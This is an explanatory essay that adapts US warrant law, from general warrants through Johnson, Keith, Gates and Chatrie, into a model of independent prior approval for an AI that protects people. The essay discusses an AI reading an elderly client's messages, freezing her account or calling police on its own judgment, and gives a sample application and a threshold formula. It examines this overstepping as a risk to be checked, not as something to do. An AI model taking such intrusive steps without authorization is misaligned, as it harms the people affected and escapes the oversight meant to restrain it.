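# Warrants and independent prior authorization as a model for protective action by AI

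## What is a warrant, and why ask before acting instead of answering for it afterwards?

A warrant is an order in which a neutral official permits a specific intrusion before it happens. In the United States, the familiar example is the search of a home. A police officer swears to the facts behind a suspicion, and a magistrate (a judge or lesser judicial officer) decides whether those facts are enough. The officer may enter only after the magistrate approves, and may look only for what the warrant describes. The decision is *ex parte*, meaning that the magistrate hears only from the applicant, and the householder usually learns of the warrant when the police arrive. The other side can respond only later, if at all. FindLaw's *The Need for a Warrant to Conduct a Search or Seizure* explains that a defendant can contest the warrant once a search has turned up something incriminating and a prosecution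 has followed.

A warrant is a form of prior independent authorization, a rule that nobody may take certain listed actions until someone outside the acting body has approved them. Police searches are one application, and an AI system whose job is to protect people might be another.

Suppose an AI pays an elderly client's bills and monitors her accounts. Over several weeks it notices a series of transfers to a new payee, each larger than the last, in a pattern that resembles fraud. It could read her private messages to find out who is asking for the money, freeze the account, or call the police. Each of these would be a protective action, meaning an act done to prevent harm to someone, whether or not that person asked for it. Each would also be an intrusive act, meaning one that enters, watches, takes, restricts or discloses what a person is entitled to keep to herself. The transfers may be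 fraudulent, but the client may also be helping a grandson pay for a roof repair.

Should such a system have to get an outsider's approval before it does any of these things? Would that requirement restrain it, or would the outsider come to approve requests out of habit? American courts have argued over the same requirement for police officers for more than two centuries.

### General warrants and the Fourth Amendment

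The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1791, is a single sentence with two parts. The first protects the people's right "to be secure in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" from "unreasonable" searches and seizures. The second requires a warrant to have "probable cause" (roughly, a fair probability, based on sworn facts, that evidence of a crime will be in the place named), a supporting oath, and a particular description of "the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be seized". The amendment does not explicitly require a warrant for a search, and lawyers still argue about whether it implies one.

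The drafters of the Fourth Amendment had a particular abuse in mind, the general warrant, which let its bearer search and arrest wherever his suspicions led. In April 1763 John Wilkes, an English politician, attacked the king's ministers in issue 45 of his weekly, the *North Briton*. Three days later Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, signed a warrant to find and arrest the paper's authors, printers and publishers, without naming them, and to seize their papers. Donohue (2016), in *The Original Fourth Amendment*, quotes Wilkes's butler's account of the search, in which the messengers filled a sack with every paper they could find, then fetched a smith to open the locks. The encyclopedia entry *Fourth Amendment, Historical Origins of* reports that this one warrant led to searches of at least five houses and the arrest of forty-nine people, most of them innocent.

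Halifax's messengers had already spent four hours in the house of John Entick, who wrote for another opposition paper, in November 1762. Their warrant named Entick, but it covered all his papers. Wilkes and Entick both sued for trespass, and juries awarded them large sums. Charles Pratt, the chief justice who heard both cases, held that the common law gave ministers no power to issue such warrants. American colonists resented customs officers' writs of assistance, which Justia, an online legal reference, describes as general warrants to enter any house in search of prohibited or untaxed goods.

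Halifax approved these searches before the messengers set out. But he was a minister in the government that the papers were mocking, and his approval let the messengers choose what to take and, in Wilkes's case, whom to arrest. If the company that runs the AI in the example gave it standing permission to investigate whatever looked suspicious, and it needed no other approval, the AI would hold something close to a general warrant.

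### Who should draw the inference

The usual explanation of why the approver must be independent comes from a drug case. An informer told a Seattle narcotics detective one evening that people were smoking opium in the Europe Hotel. The detective went there with four federal agents, who all recognized the smell. They followed it to Room 1, without knowing who lived there, and a woman opened the door. The detective told her to consider herself under arrest because they were going to search the room. They found opium and smoking equipment that was still warm.

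In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court held the search unlawful and reversed the woman's conviction. Justice Robert Jackson accepted that a magistrate might well have found that the smell amounted to probable cause, and that it might even have been very persuasive evidence. He wrote that the Fourth Amendment allows the police to rely on the inferences that reasonable people draw from evidence, but requires that "a neutral and detached magistrate" draw them instead of an officer "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime".

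Jackson's concern was that even an honest and skilled officer, when pursuing a culprit, has a stake in reading the signs one way. He added that if evidence good enough for a magistrate also excused officers from going to one, the warrant rule would be empty and people's homes would be safe only at the discretion of the police. He dismissed the government's excuse, which amounted to inconvenience and a slight delay. Nobody was fleeing, and only the fumes were about to disappear.

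The rule still stands, with exceptions, mainly for emergencies. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Johnson* and repeated that officers looking for evidence of a crime must generally get a warrant from a neutral magistrate.

Jackson's argument, applied to the client's money, makes the accuracy of the AI's fraud detection largely irrelevant. The five men in the hotel corridor were right about the opium. A system that a company has built to catch fraud, and grades on how much it catches, is in roughly the same position as those men. A good record of catching fraud would be a reason for a reviewer to approve its actions quickly, but not a reason to go without a reviewer.

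### Can an outsider judge?

The obvious reply is that someone pursuing a suspect knows more about the case than an outsider does. The government made this argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), known as the Keith case after the trial judge. Three defendants were charged with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them, Plamondon, was accused of dynamiting a Central Intelligence Agency office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Agents had overheard him on wiretaps that the Attorney General had approved without going to a judge.

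The government wanted an exemption from the warrant rule for domestic security. It argued that the wiretaps were meant to gather intelligence about threats, not to build a prosecution, and that clerks and stenographers might leak information. It also argued that courts lacked the knowledge and techniques to decide whether surveillance was necessary, because security problems involved "a large number of complex and subtle factors".

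The Court ruled against the government without dissent. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, answered that judges deal with difficult matters all the time and already keep secrets in espionage cases. He added that if a threat is too subtle for senior officials to explain to a court, one may doubt whether they have probable cause. On this view, an applicant's inability to explain the grounds to a competent outsider is a reason to refuse the request.

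That is a good answer to an Attorney General, but an incomplete one, because some sound judgments are hard to explain. An experienced investigator may sense that something is wrong before she can say why, and a model trained on millions of transactions may detect a fraud from a combination of signals that nobody can put into words. Requiring an explanation first will block some of those correct guesses. Powell accepted a drawback of this general kind when he called the added burden on the Attorney General justified in a free society, but he did not try to measure it.

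Powell accepted that the tap on Plamondon may have been reasonable and that a judge might readily have allowed it. He wrote that it was still unlawful because the Fourth Amendment requires a judgment beforehand and does not leave citizens to rely on officials using their discretion well. He quoted Lord Mansfield, who said in 1765, in another of the general-warrant cases, that "the magistrate ought to judge" and ought to give the officer definite directions.

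Justice William Douglas, in a separate opinion agreeing with Powell, cited figures that Senator Edward Kennedy had collected on how long federal listening devices stayed in operation. Devices that no judge had approved averaged between 78 and 209 days, compared with 13 days for those under a court order. Court oversight cannot explain the whole difference, because intelligence work naturally runs longer than a criminal investigation. The ruling covered only domestic threats. Powell did not rule on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, and he invited Congress to write different, perhaps looser, standards for security warrants.

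### The case for settling up afterwards

Most law penalizes harmful acts afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. Drivers, for example, don't need a judge's approval for each journey, but they pay damages if they hit someone. The legal scholar William Stuntz began from this preference in a 1991 article on warrants, which *Taking Warrants Seriously* (Bar-Gill and Friedman, 2012) summarizes. Remedies after the event avoid the work of examining the many acts that do no harm. They also let a court deal with what happened instead of what might happen. And if the penalty is certain and heavy enough, people will avoid the wrongful act, so penalties should in theory prevent as much harm as a permission requirement would. Anyone who wants to require permission in advance therefore has to show that penalties fail.

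The two main penalties for an unlawful search are money damages and the exclusionary rule, under which a court keeps improperly obtained evidence out of a criminal trial. Sometimes the whole prosecution fails as a result. *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* (2024), a book chapter on robots and the Fourth Amendment, points out that the Supreme Court recognizes no individual right to exclusion and defends the rule only as a deterrent to the police. The rule is therefore not meant to compensate the person whose home the police entered.

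Bar-Gill and Friedman, then law professors at New York University, argue that neither excluding evidence nor awarding damages does much to deter unlawful searches. The standards for a lawful search are so uncertain that officers often cannot tell whether a search meets them. Damages are largely unavailable because officials have immunity. In 2011 the Supreme Court held, without dissent, that an Attorney General did not have to pay damages for a man's pretextual detention under a statute meant for witnesses. In another decision that year, the majority suggested that excluding evidence should become a "last resort".

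Hindsight also makes review after a search less reliable. Stuntz attributed the warrant's survival to the failings of exclusion and damages. The hardest failing to cure is that a judge who knows what the police found will judge the search differently, which Bar-Gill and Friedman call "ex post bias". By the time a defendant asks a court to exclude the evidence, the judge knows the police found drugs or a gun, and is understandably reluctant to let a plainly guilty person go because the officer's grounds were weak.

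Suppose officers search a hundred homes, each on the same weak tip, and find drugs in ten. Those ten cases go to court, where every judge sees a tip that proved correct. The other ninety households have the most to complain about, but no prosecutor will bring their searches before a judge. Powell wrote in the Keith case that review after surveillance never reaches the surveillance that led to no prosecution. Douglas added that people who do not know about a wiretap cannot sue over it. A magistrate who rules beforehand would see all hundred requests, without knowing what any of the searches would find.

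The client with the AI has the same problem as the ninety, but worse, because she may never learn that the system read her messages if it finds nothing. If it finds a swindler, hardly anyone will ask afterwards whether it had enough evidence to start reading.

### What a warrant adds, and how it might fail

Bar-Gill and Friedman propose requiring a warrant whenever getting one is feasible, that is, in everything short of an emergency. They expect this to work in two ways. Officers will drop requests that they know a magistrate would refuse. Having to write down their reasons will also make officers stop and think, and a search that seemed sensible in the heat of the moment may then no longer seem so. This second effect doesn't depend on the magistrate, so it would occur even if the magistrate were careless.

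Bar-Gill and Friedman's evidence for the claim about giving reasons comes from Pittsburgh, where a court-supervised settlement required the police to report their searches under strict rules. The number of searches fell fairly dramatically, while crime rates seem not to have changed meaningfully. This is only one city, and the police there had to document their searches but didn't need anyone's approval. The episode therefore supports the claim about giving reasons but doesn't show whether review by a magistrate adds anything more. Bar-Gill and Friedman nearly concede this when they suggest that, where warrants are too burdensome, a written record made before the search might bring similar benefits. That concession is awkward for AI because writing out reasons slows an officer down and gives them time to calm down, whereas a language model can produce a page of reasons in seconds at almost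 no cost. With an AI, the restraint may have to come mostly from whoever reads the reasons.

A third gain is that remedies can rest on a clearer test. Judging whether a search was reasonable invites hindsight, but whether the police had a warrant is a yes-or-no question whose answer doesn't depend on what they found. Bar-Gill and Friedman therefore want to keep penalties but base them on whether the police had a warrant. They also answer the complaint that warrants cause delay, noting that Florida police have used Skype to get a judge's permission to draw blood from suspected drunk drivers, and that some states have posted judges at roadside checkpoints.

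All this assumes that the reviewer actually examines applications, or at least that officers expect it. The old worry about "rubber stamps" has some basis. *Unwarranted Warrants* (2025) examined nearly three years of Utah applications and found that judges eventually approved more than 98 percent. Part of the proposed answer to this worry is to forbid officers to choose a magistrate they think friendly.

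### The warrant as a shield

Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar, has a more radical objection, which is that the modern rule gets the history backwards. An eighteenth-century official who broke into a house could expect a suit for trespass, in which a jury would decide whether he had behaved reasonably. A warrant gave him immunity. In Amar's 1994 reading, the drafters therefore regarded warrants as a danger. They restricted warrants in the second half of the Amendment so that officials could not easily obtain that immunity, and in the first half they required only that searches be reasonable. Wilkes and Entick suit his argument rather well. No magistrate protected either of them, and the government's warrants were supposed to protect the messengers. The remedy, so far as there was one, was a large jury award afterwards.

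Donohue disputes Amar's history. She finds that he relied heavily on a 1967 lecture by Telford Taylor that had little documentary evidence behind it. He also inferred that warrants were unnecessary from a 1789 customs law, because it authorized warrants for searching houses but did not expressly forbid searching without one. That omission does not show that warrantless searches were allowed. In her account, "unreasonable" meant "against the reason of the common law", and the common law did not let officials force their way into a home without a specific warrant unless they were chasing a known felon. She also asks why anyone restricted warrants if juries were such an effective check.

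Donohue has the stronger historical argument. Bar-Gill and Friedman also call Amar's theory shaky, though they observed in 2012 that it was gaining ground on the Supreme Court. But Amar's practical point still holds. Whoever approves an act takes on some of the responsibility for it, and the person who carries it out can later point to the approval. Donohue replies that a warrant need not confer immunity, because a jury could still ask whether the officer acted from malice or exceeded the warrant's terms. The law could treat approvals that way, but American courts have in one important respect done the opposite.

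They have done so through the good-faith exception to the exclusionary rule. If officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later turns out to be invalid, the court may still admit the evidence. The rule is meant to deter misconduct, and there is little to deter in an officer who asked a magistrate and did as the magistrate allowed. In *Chatrie*, after a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant that made Google hand over location data for every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. The data led them to Okello Chatrie. The trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Amendment but admitted the evidence because, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the officer who applied for the warrant reasonably believed he was acting properly. The same newspaper reports that in a separate case a federal appeals court in New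 Orleans had called such warrants general warrants, which the Constitution forbids outright. The Supreme Court has since ruled that getting the data was a search and sent the question of the warrant's validity back to the appeals court in Chatrie's case, without taking up good faith.

So a warrant can leave the person searched worse off than she would be without one if the magistrate barely reviewed the application. She loses part of her claim afterwards, even though nobody properly scrutinized the search beforehand. A company whose AI reads a client's messages would have a strong reason to want an approval on file, and a careless reviewer's approval might protect it as well as a careful one's. Any scheme that adapts warrants for AI has to decide how much an approval should excuse, and it doesn't have to copy the good-faith exception.

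### Acts that cannot be undone

Whether it is better to ask first or pay compensation later depends on the act. John Glynn, who represented Wilkes at the trial in 1763, told the court that for other offences an acknowledgement might make amends, but that for exposing a man's most private affairs "no reparation whatsoever could be made". A jury can award the cost of a broken lock, and it can also award money for the reading of private letters, as it did here, but whoever read the letters still knows what was in them.

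Reading the client's messages is like reading the letters, because no order can restore her privacy once the AI has gone through them and perhaps passed a summary to the company that runs it. Freezing the account is easier to reverse, although a missed rent payment or a bounced check can do harm that outlasts the freeze. A call to the police is harder to undo. The AI can withdraw the accusation, but the officers will still have heard it, and if the payee really is her grandson, the family will remember it too. Compensation also depends on someone noticing the wrong and complaining, which an elderly person who relies on the system to watch her affairs is badly placed to do. When an act is hard to notice and impossible to reverse, penalties afterwards are of little use, and only review beforehand can prevent the loss.

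The same reasoning can favor speed. Money sent to a fraudster abroad may be as unrecoverable as a disclosed secret, and the victim might send more during the wait for a reviewer. American law handles this conflict by keeping the general rule that a warrant comes first and making exceptions for emergencies.

### A model, and not yet a law for private AI

None of this currently binds the AI in the example, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those who act for it. A private company that is not working with the authorities can look through what its customers have entrusted to it without triggering the Amendment, though contracts, banking rules and privacy statutes may still limit it. Justice Samuel Alito has remarked that some of the greatest threats to individual privacy may now come from powerful private companies, and that the Amendment does not apply to them.

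*Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* argues that courts should stop limiting the Fourth Amendment to government agents. The amendment's text doesn't mention government agents. America had no professional police forces when the states ratified it, and colonists hated writs of assistance partly because they let private persons, even servants, conduct searches. The chapter concedes that many of the culprits in the old cases were officials, if only minor ones, or took orders from officials. Its reading remains a proposal that goes against settled doctrine.

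Even against the police, the client's protection would be uneven. *United States v. Miller* (1976) held that depositors have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the checks and deposit slips their bank holds. *Chatrie* left that decision standing but treated emails, photographs and calendars as a person's own even when they are on a company's servers. Of the things the AI might look at, the Amendment therefore gives the most protection to her messages and very little to the payment records that raised the suspicion. Because the Amendment restrains only the state, any duty for a private AI to ask someone before opening those messages would have to come from a statute, a contract or the people who build it.

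## What must the applicant show, and how narrowly is permission drawn?

Anyone who requires an AI to get approval before taking protective action will have to decide what the AI must tell the reviewer and how much an approval should allow. Police warrant applications are the obvious model, because American courts have spent decades deciding which ones are adequate. An officer normally submits a draft warrant and an affidavit, which is a written statement, under oath, of the facts behind the request. The Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026), a short guide for the US Congress, adds that a federal magistrate may take sworn testimony instead of an affidavit where that is reasonable.

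### Linking the facts to the place

An officer seeking a warrant must show a fair probability that evidence of the crime is in the particular place to be searched, a link that lawyers call the nexus. Strong evidence against a person is not enough to search that person's home. In two cases in the Congressional Research Service guide, courts had to decide whether officers had shown this link. In *United States v. Garza*, officers had documented a man's part in delivering cocaine but had no evidence about his home. The court still upheld the warrant for the home, reasoning that drug dealers are likely to keep evidence where they live. In *United States v. Wilson*, a man had pulled out a gun during an argument in a Waffle House, and the court held the warrant for his girlfriend's apartment invalid.

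In the second case, *United States v. Wilson* (Willett, 2025), a detective described the argument, the greenish pistol with its drum magazine, and the victim's choice of Ricky Wilson from six photographs. About the apartment, he wrote only that Wilson's girlfriend rented it, that witnesses had seen Wilson there, and that the police believed the gun and related items were inside. He gave no reason for that belief. Writing for a federal appeals court, Judge Don Willett thought the detective's account was probably enough to arrest Wilson, but called the search "a hunch dressed in paperwork". He reasoned that people keep passports and bank records at home, while a gun in a backpack moves around, and that two weeks had passed. The officers found a gun in the apartment, but the court kept it out of evidence, with one judge dissenting.

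The two rulings are hard to reconcile, since neither set of officers had specific facts about what was in the home. The courts were willing to generalize about where dealers keep their evidence but not about where people keep their guns. An AI trained on millions of accounts would have many such generalizations, and a reviewer would have to decide which of them could substitute for a fact about the client.

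The facts must also be fresh, and how quickly they go stale depends on what the police are looking for. In *United States v. Abboud*, a court allowed a search in 2002 for records of financial crimes from 1999, because businesses make records to keep them. Old drug crimes are weaker grounds for a search. *United States v. Earl Griffin, Jr* (Benjamin, 2026) rejected a 21-page affidavit for a house in Maryland next to what the police called an open-air drug market. The only crime the police had placed inside the house dated from 2006, thirteen years before the warrant. The recent deals had happened in front of the house or at neighboring properties, although a relative of the defendant had walked in and out of the house around the time of some of them. The trial judge had thought this sufficient, but two of the three appeals judges found that each fact was too old, unconnected to the house,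 or both.

### All the circumstances together

An application can succeed without a single decisive fact. In May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter claiming that a couple, Lance and Sue Gates, lived by selling drugs. It said that Sue would drive to Florida on May 3 and leave the car for someone to load, and that Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it back. A detective found that an L. Gates had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for May 5. Federal agents watched Lance arrive, go to a motel room in Susan Gates's name, and leave at seven the next morning with a woman in a car heading north. A judge issued a warrant to search the car and the house. When the couple got home, the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

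In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the warrant. It agreed that the letter alone was not enough, since nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or how the writer knew. Some lower courts had required an informer's tip to pass separate tests of honesty and knowledge. The Court replaced these with one practical judgment on all the circumstances, in which strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. A short trip to Florida is innocent by itself, but it was more suspicious because the writer had predicted it. The writer was wrong that Sue would fly home, since she came back in the car, but the Court did not require the prediction to be perfect.

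Even under the new standard, an officer cannot get a warrant by swearing only that he has reliable information and believes it. That gives the magistrate nothing to judge, and the magistrate's approval cannot be "a mere ratification of the bare conclusions of others". Beyond that minimum the standard is loose, and later courts defer to the magistrate, asking only whether there was a substantial basis for the decision. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, worried that if courts picked affidavits apart, the police might stop applying for warrants and hope that some exception would cover their searches. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called phrases like "common sense" code words for an overly permissive attitude to the police. Because the standard is loose and later review is deferential, the decision depends mostly on the first person who reads the application.

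Like the Florida trip, each of the client's transfers is innocent by itself. But an AI that notices a pattern in past payments lacks what the Bloomingdale police had, a prediction that came true. Its case would be stronger if it correctly predicted the date and size of the next transfer.

### Why there is no percentage

The U.S. Supreme Court will not put a number on "fair probability." In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), it said that probable cause cannot be turned into percentages, because the standard deals with probabilities and depends on all the circumstances. An officer in that case had found cocaine behind the rear armrest of a car, and he arrested all three men inside when none would say whose it was. If exactly one of them owned it and nothing pointed to any of them in particular, the chance for each was one in three. The Court avoided that calculation by inferring that the three were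 probably in business together, and it upheld the arrest.

In *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2011) writes that the Court's reason for refusing to put a number on probable cause "is no explanation at all," since probabilities are exactly what people put numbers on. He supports the refusal, but because affidavits are incomplete. They list the steps that produced evidence, usually omit those that produced nothing, and always omit those the police decided not to take.

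Kerr argues that if courts fixed probable cause at 47 percent, magistrates would check whether the evidence exceeded that number and stop wondering what the police had left out. Suppose the police want to search a Harvard dormitory room for marijuana, and their only evidence is a reliable study that found the drug in 60 percent of Harvard's rooms. This exceeds the threshold, but most people hesitate to approve the search. Kerr thinks they are right, because the police must have had some reason for choosing this room and have not given it. The omitted facts could lower the probability. If undercover officers had already linked half the rooms to drugs, 90 percent of those rooms contained marijuana, and this room was in the other half, then its chance would be only 30 percent, given the overall figure of 60 percent. The police might also own a cheap, lawful detector that is 99 percent reliable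 and have chosen not to use it at this door.

This is plausible, though Kerr's evidence is general research on how people misjudge probabilities, and he reports no test on magistrates. Intuition also has a drawback that he mentions only in a footnote. When a researcher asked 166 federal judges to quantify probable cause, their answers ranged from 10 to 90 percent, with an average of 44.52. A householder's privacy therefore depends a good deal on which judge is on duty. *Getting Beyond Intuition* (2013), a law review article, accepts that a number would give a false sense of precision in complex cases, but identifies some cases where the advantages of vagueness "all but disappear". An alarm with a measured error rate looks like such a case. A reviewer of an AI's request could reasonably require the number and, to get the facts Kerr worries about, a log of every check the system ran, including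 those that found nothing.

### False statements and missing ones

The law is stricter about lies than about omissions. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a ruling by Delaware's highest court that a defendant could never challenge the truth of what an officer swore to get a warrant. A defendant can now get a hearing by making a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. A bare accusation is not enough, and the false statement must have been necessary to the finding of probable cause. If the defendant then proves the falsehood, and the rest of the affidavit cannot support the warrant, the court voids the warrant and excludes what the search produced.

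Lower courts have extended *Franks* to facts that officers deliberately or recklessly withheld. Kerr doubts that the extension has much effect, because people rarely learn what the police left out and so cannot complain about it. Honest mistakes do not count under *Franks*, which makes it an awkward test for a language model, since a model can produce a false statement without any intention. For an AI, it would be simpler to cancel the approval whenever a statement that mattered to it turns out to be wrong.

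### Describing what may be taken

Particularity limits the search after the magistrate has approved it. The warrant must describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized in enough detail that the officers do not choose for themselves what to look for. Courts allow some generality in these descriptions. In *United States v. Chaney*, a warrant let officers seize "patient files" from a doctor suspected of writing fraudulent prescriptions. The court accepted it because the warrant tied the seizure to a scheme that the affidavit described at length. In *United States v. Janus Industries*, a general description of drug paraphernalia was enough to search a shop that sold little else, since the police could hardly have listed every item.

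In *United States v. Cardwell*, by contrast, the warrant covered a business's papers and was limited only to evidence of federal tax evasion. The court held it invalid, partly because the officers carrying out the search would have had to decide for themselves what the tax statute covered. An AI that asked to read "any messages relevant to fraud" would likewise be left to decide which messages were relevant.

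### The stricter rules for wiretaps

Permission to wiretap covers conversations that have not happened yet, many of them with people nobody suspects. Congress has therefore added conditions beyond those of an ordinary warrant. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, the applicant must explain which other methods investigators have tried without success, or why they would probably fail or be too dangerous. The applicant must also disclose every earlier application the officials behind the request know of that involved the same people or places, and what the judge did with it, which makes it harder to take a refused request to a friendlier judge.

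An order lasts only as long as its purpose requires, up to thirty days. To get an extension, the applicant must apply again and report what the tap has produced so far or explain why it has produced nothing. While the tap runs, officers must minimize their interception of conversations that the order does not cover. The statute allows the judge to require regular progress reports but does not mandate them.

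When the tap ends, the officers hand the recordings to the judge, who seals them. The law requires that they be kept for at least ten years, and even after that nobody may destroy them without the judge's order. Within ninety days of the end of the tap, the people named in the order must receive notice of it, including whether the officers intercepted anything, unless a judge postpones the notice for good cause. The notice partly solves the problem of the searches that find nothing, because the target learns of the tap even if no prosecution follows.

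Most of these conditions would suit an AI applying to read someone's messages. The first is probably the most useful, because the AI could often just ask the person what is going on.

### Everyone near the credit union

Wiretap applicants usually know whose conversations they want, but the police in *Chatrie* had no suspect, so they asked for data on everyone inside a circle around the robbery. Their warrant set out three steps. Google first gave them the locations, but not the names, of 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The officers picked nine users and received two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle. They then picked three and received their names, including Chatrie's.

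The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining a phone's location records from Google was a search. The records located the phone to within about twenty meters roughly every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of such data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan answered that even a short record can reveal a great deal about a person's life, and that whether something is a search cannot depend on what it finds.

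To decide whether the warrant was valid, the appeals court must test each of its three steps for probable cause and particularity. Chatrie compares the first step to a general warrant. The government replies that there was probable cause to believe that Google had information that would help solve the crime. The dispute is largely about whether the police need grounds to suspect each person or only grounds to think the database contains useful information. An older ruling, which the Court recalled in *Pringle*, helps Chatrie. It held that officers with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender had no right to pat down the customers merely because they were there. But the government can say that the first step only collected location points without names, which is less intrusive than searching customers' pockets.

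The second and third steps are harder to defend. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion that the warrant gave no criteria for narrowing the list and did not strictly require the officers to narrow it. They first asked for more data on all 19 users, and cut the number to nine only because Google insisted. The data traced three of the nine to or from homes, a school and a hospital. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a July commentary, it is still unknown whether anyone can draft a valid warrant of this type. Google can no longer comply with one because it moved the data onto users' phones in 2025, but many other apps still collect locations.

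A system that scans every client's payments for signs of fraud does something like Google's first step. Justice Jackson's objection suggests that approval for the scan should not also let the system choose whose messages to open.

### An application to read the client's messages

With these rules in mind, the AI's request about the elderly client might read as follows. All the details are invented.

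> The system requests permission to read the messages between the client and one telephone number, from October 3 to today, December 5. It asks for nothing else on her phone or in her email, and will not open messages with her doctor or lawyer. Since October 4 the client has sent six payments to a payee she had never paid before: $200, $350, $600, $900, $1,400 and $2,200. She sent the last one two days ago. The number first appears on October 3 in her phone bill, which the system pays, and the bill lists texts with it in the hour before each payment. Some facts suggest the payments may be legitimate. The client has a grandson who owns a house, and the payments could be installments for a roof. Her bank has raised no alert, and the system found no mention of the payee in published fraud reports. Yesterday the system asked the client about the payments, and she said they were a family matter.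 In the past year the company investigated 200 clients with similar payments and confirmed fraud in 60 cases, so the system estimates the chance of fraud at 0.3. The system will read the messages once, within 48 hours, and stop as soon as they show what the payments are for. It will give the reviewer a sealed record of everything it opened, and will tell the client within 30 days. It has made no earlier request about her.

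The phone bill links the payments to the messages, whereas the Waffle House detective never showed such a link for the apartment. The facts are fresh and the request is narrow, but a careful reviewer might still send it back. Like the study of Harvard's rooms, the estimate of 0.3 describes a group rather than this particular client. The system also skipped the easy step of checking whether the telephone number belongs to the grandson. Finally, it is proposing to read the client's messages because it does not accept the answer she gave.

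### A threshold for forecasts

Probable cause is about evidence of a crime. A protective AI also needs a forecast, because it wants to prevent a payment that the client has not yet made, and some of the harms it watches for, such as a fall or a missed dose of medicine, involve no crime at all. Safety inspectors have a similar difficulty, which American law handles with a lower standard. For an AI, one option is to state the threshold openly. Let *p* be the chance that the harm will happen if nobody acts, *a* the share of it that the act would avert, *H* the size of the harm, and *C* the cost of the intrusion in the same units. The AI may act only if

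*p* × *a* × *H* > *C*

Suppose losing the client's savings is a harm of 100, reading the messages and acting on them would avert half of it, and reading them does a harm of 10. Then *p* must exceed 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.2. The application's *p* is 0.3, so it passes. More intrusive acts need a higher *p*, as the table shows with *H* fixed at 100 and the other inputs also made up.

| Act | *a* | *C* | *p* must exceed | Net benefit if *p* = 0.3 |
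|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the next payment for a day | 0.4 | 2 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Read messages with one number | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Call the police | 0.6 | 30 | 0.5 | −12 |

The last column shows a problem with comparing each act only with doing nothing, as the formula does. Reading the messages passes, even though holding the payment would do more good and less harm. The wiretap rule about other methods fills this gap, but a reviewer would need to apply it separately.

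The formula also depends on the estimate of *p*, which is easy to get wrong. Kerr borrows an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a witness who is right 80 percent of the time reports that a blue taxi caused an accident. If only 15 percent of the city's taxis are blue, the chance that the witness is right is 41 percent. Likewise, if a fraud alarm is right 80 percent of the time and 15 percent of comparable clients are victims, *p* is 0.41 and the AI may read the messages. If only 2 percent are victims, *p* falls below 0.08 and the AI may not read them.

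A very large *H* lets the AI act on very weak evidence. If the harm is set at 10,000, the AI may read messages whenever *p* exceeds 0.002. Of every thousand people at that level of risk, it would read the messages of about 998 who were in no danger. The applicant supplies the figures, so one who feared a catastrophe could justify something close to a general warrant. The *Gates* standard has no term for the size of the harm, so the seriousness of a crime does not by itself reduce the evidence the police need.

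The formula also doesn't account for who the intrusion affects. The people who write to the client lose privacy too, and gain nothing if her savings are safe. She may also have rights that a reviewer should not weigh against benefits. If she is a competent adult, she is entitled to give her money to a grandson, or to someone her family dislikes, even when the gift is unwise. Making *C* very large would not fully protect that right, because a large enough *H* would still override it. It is safer to decide first which acts are off limits and apply the threshold only to the rest. In the application above, the client's messages with her doctor and lawyer are off limits whatever the value of *p*.

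## When may one act first and ask afterwards?

The request to read the elderly client's messages could wait a day for an answer. But if the AI hears her fall and then hears nothing more, she may die before a reviewer finishes reading the application. American law makes an exception for exigent circumstances, emergencies that leave no time to get a warrant. The police may enter a home without a warrant to fight a fire, chase a fleeing suspect, stop someone from destroying evidence, or help a person in danger.

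Entry to help a person in danger is called emergency aid. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case* (2026) distinguishes it from other exigent circumstances by its purpose, which is public safety rather than criminal investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court has usually treated emergency aid as one kind of exigent circumstance, but its purpose affects how much evidence officers need. Officers need probable cause as well as an emergency to enter a home to prevent the destruction of evidence, but the standard for entering to save a life is less well defined.

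### A fight seen through a window

At about 3 a.m. one day in July 2000, four officers answered a complaint about a loud party in Brigham City, Utah. From the backyard they could see into the kitchen, where four adults were struggling to hold a teenager. The teenager broke free and punched one of the adults, who spat blood into the sink. An officer opened the screen door and shouted, but nobody noticed, so he stepped inside and shouted again. The fight stopped, and the officers arrested several people for minor offenses.

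Utah's highest court held the entry unlawful, reasoning that the punch had not caused a serious enough injury and that the officers had come to enforce the law, not to give first aid. In *Brigham City, Utah v. Stuart* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Officers may enter if they have an "objectively reasonable basis" for thinking that someone inside is badly hurt or soon will be. They do not have to wait for a second punch to knock someone out, and it does not matter whether they hoped to help the victim or make arrests.

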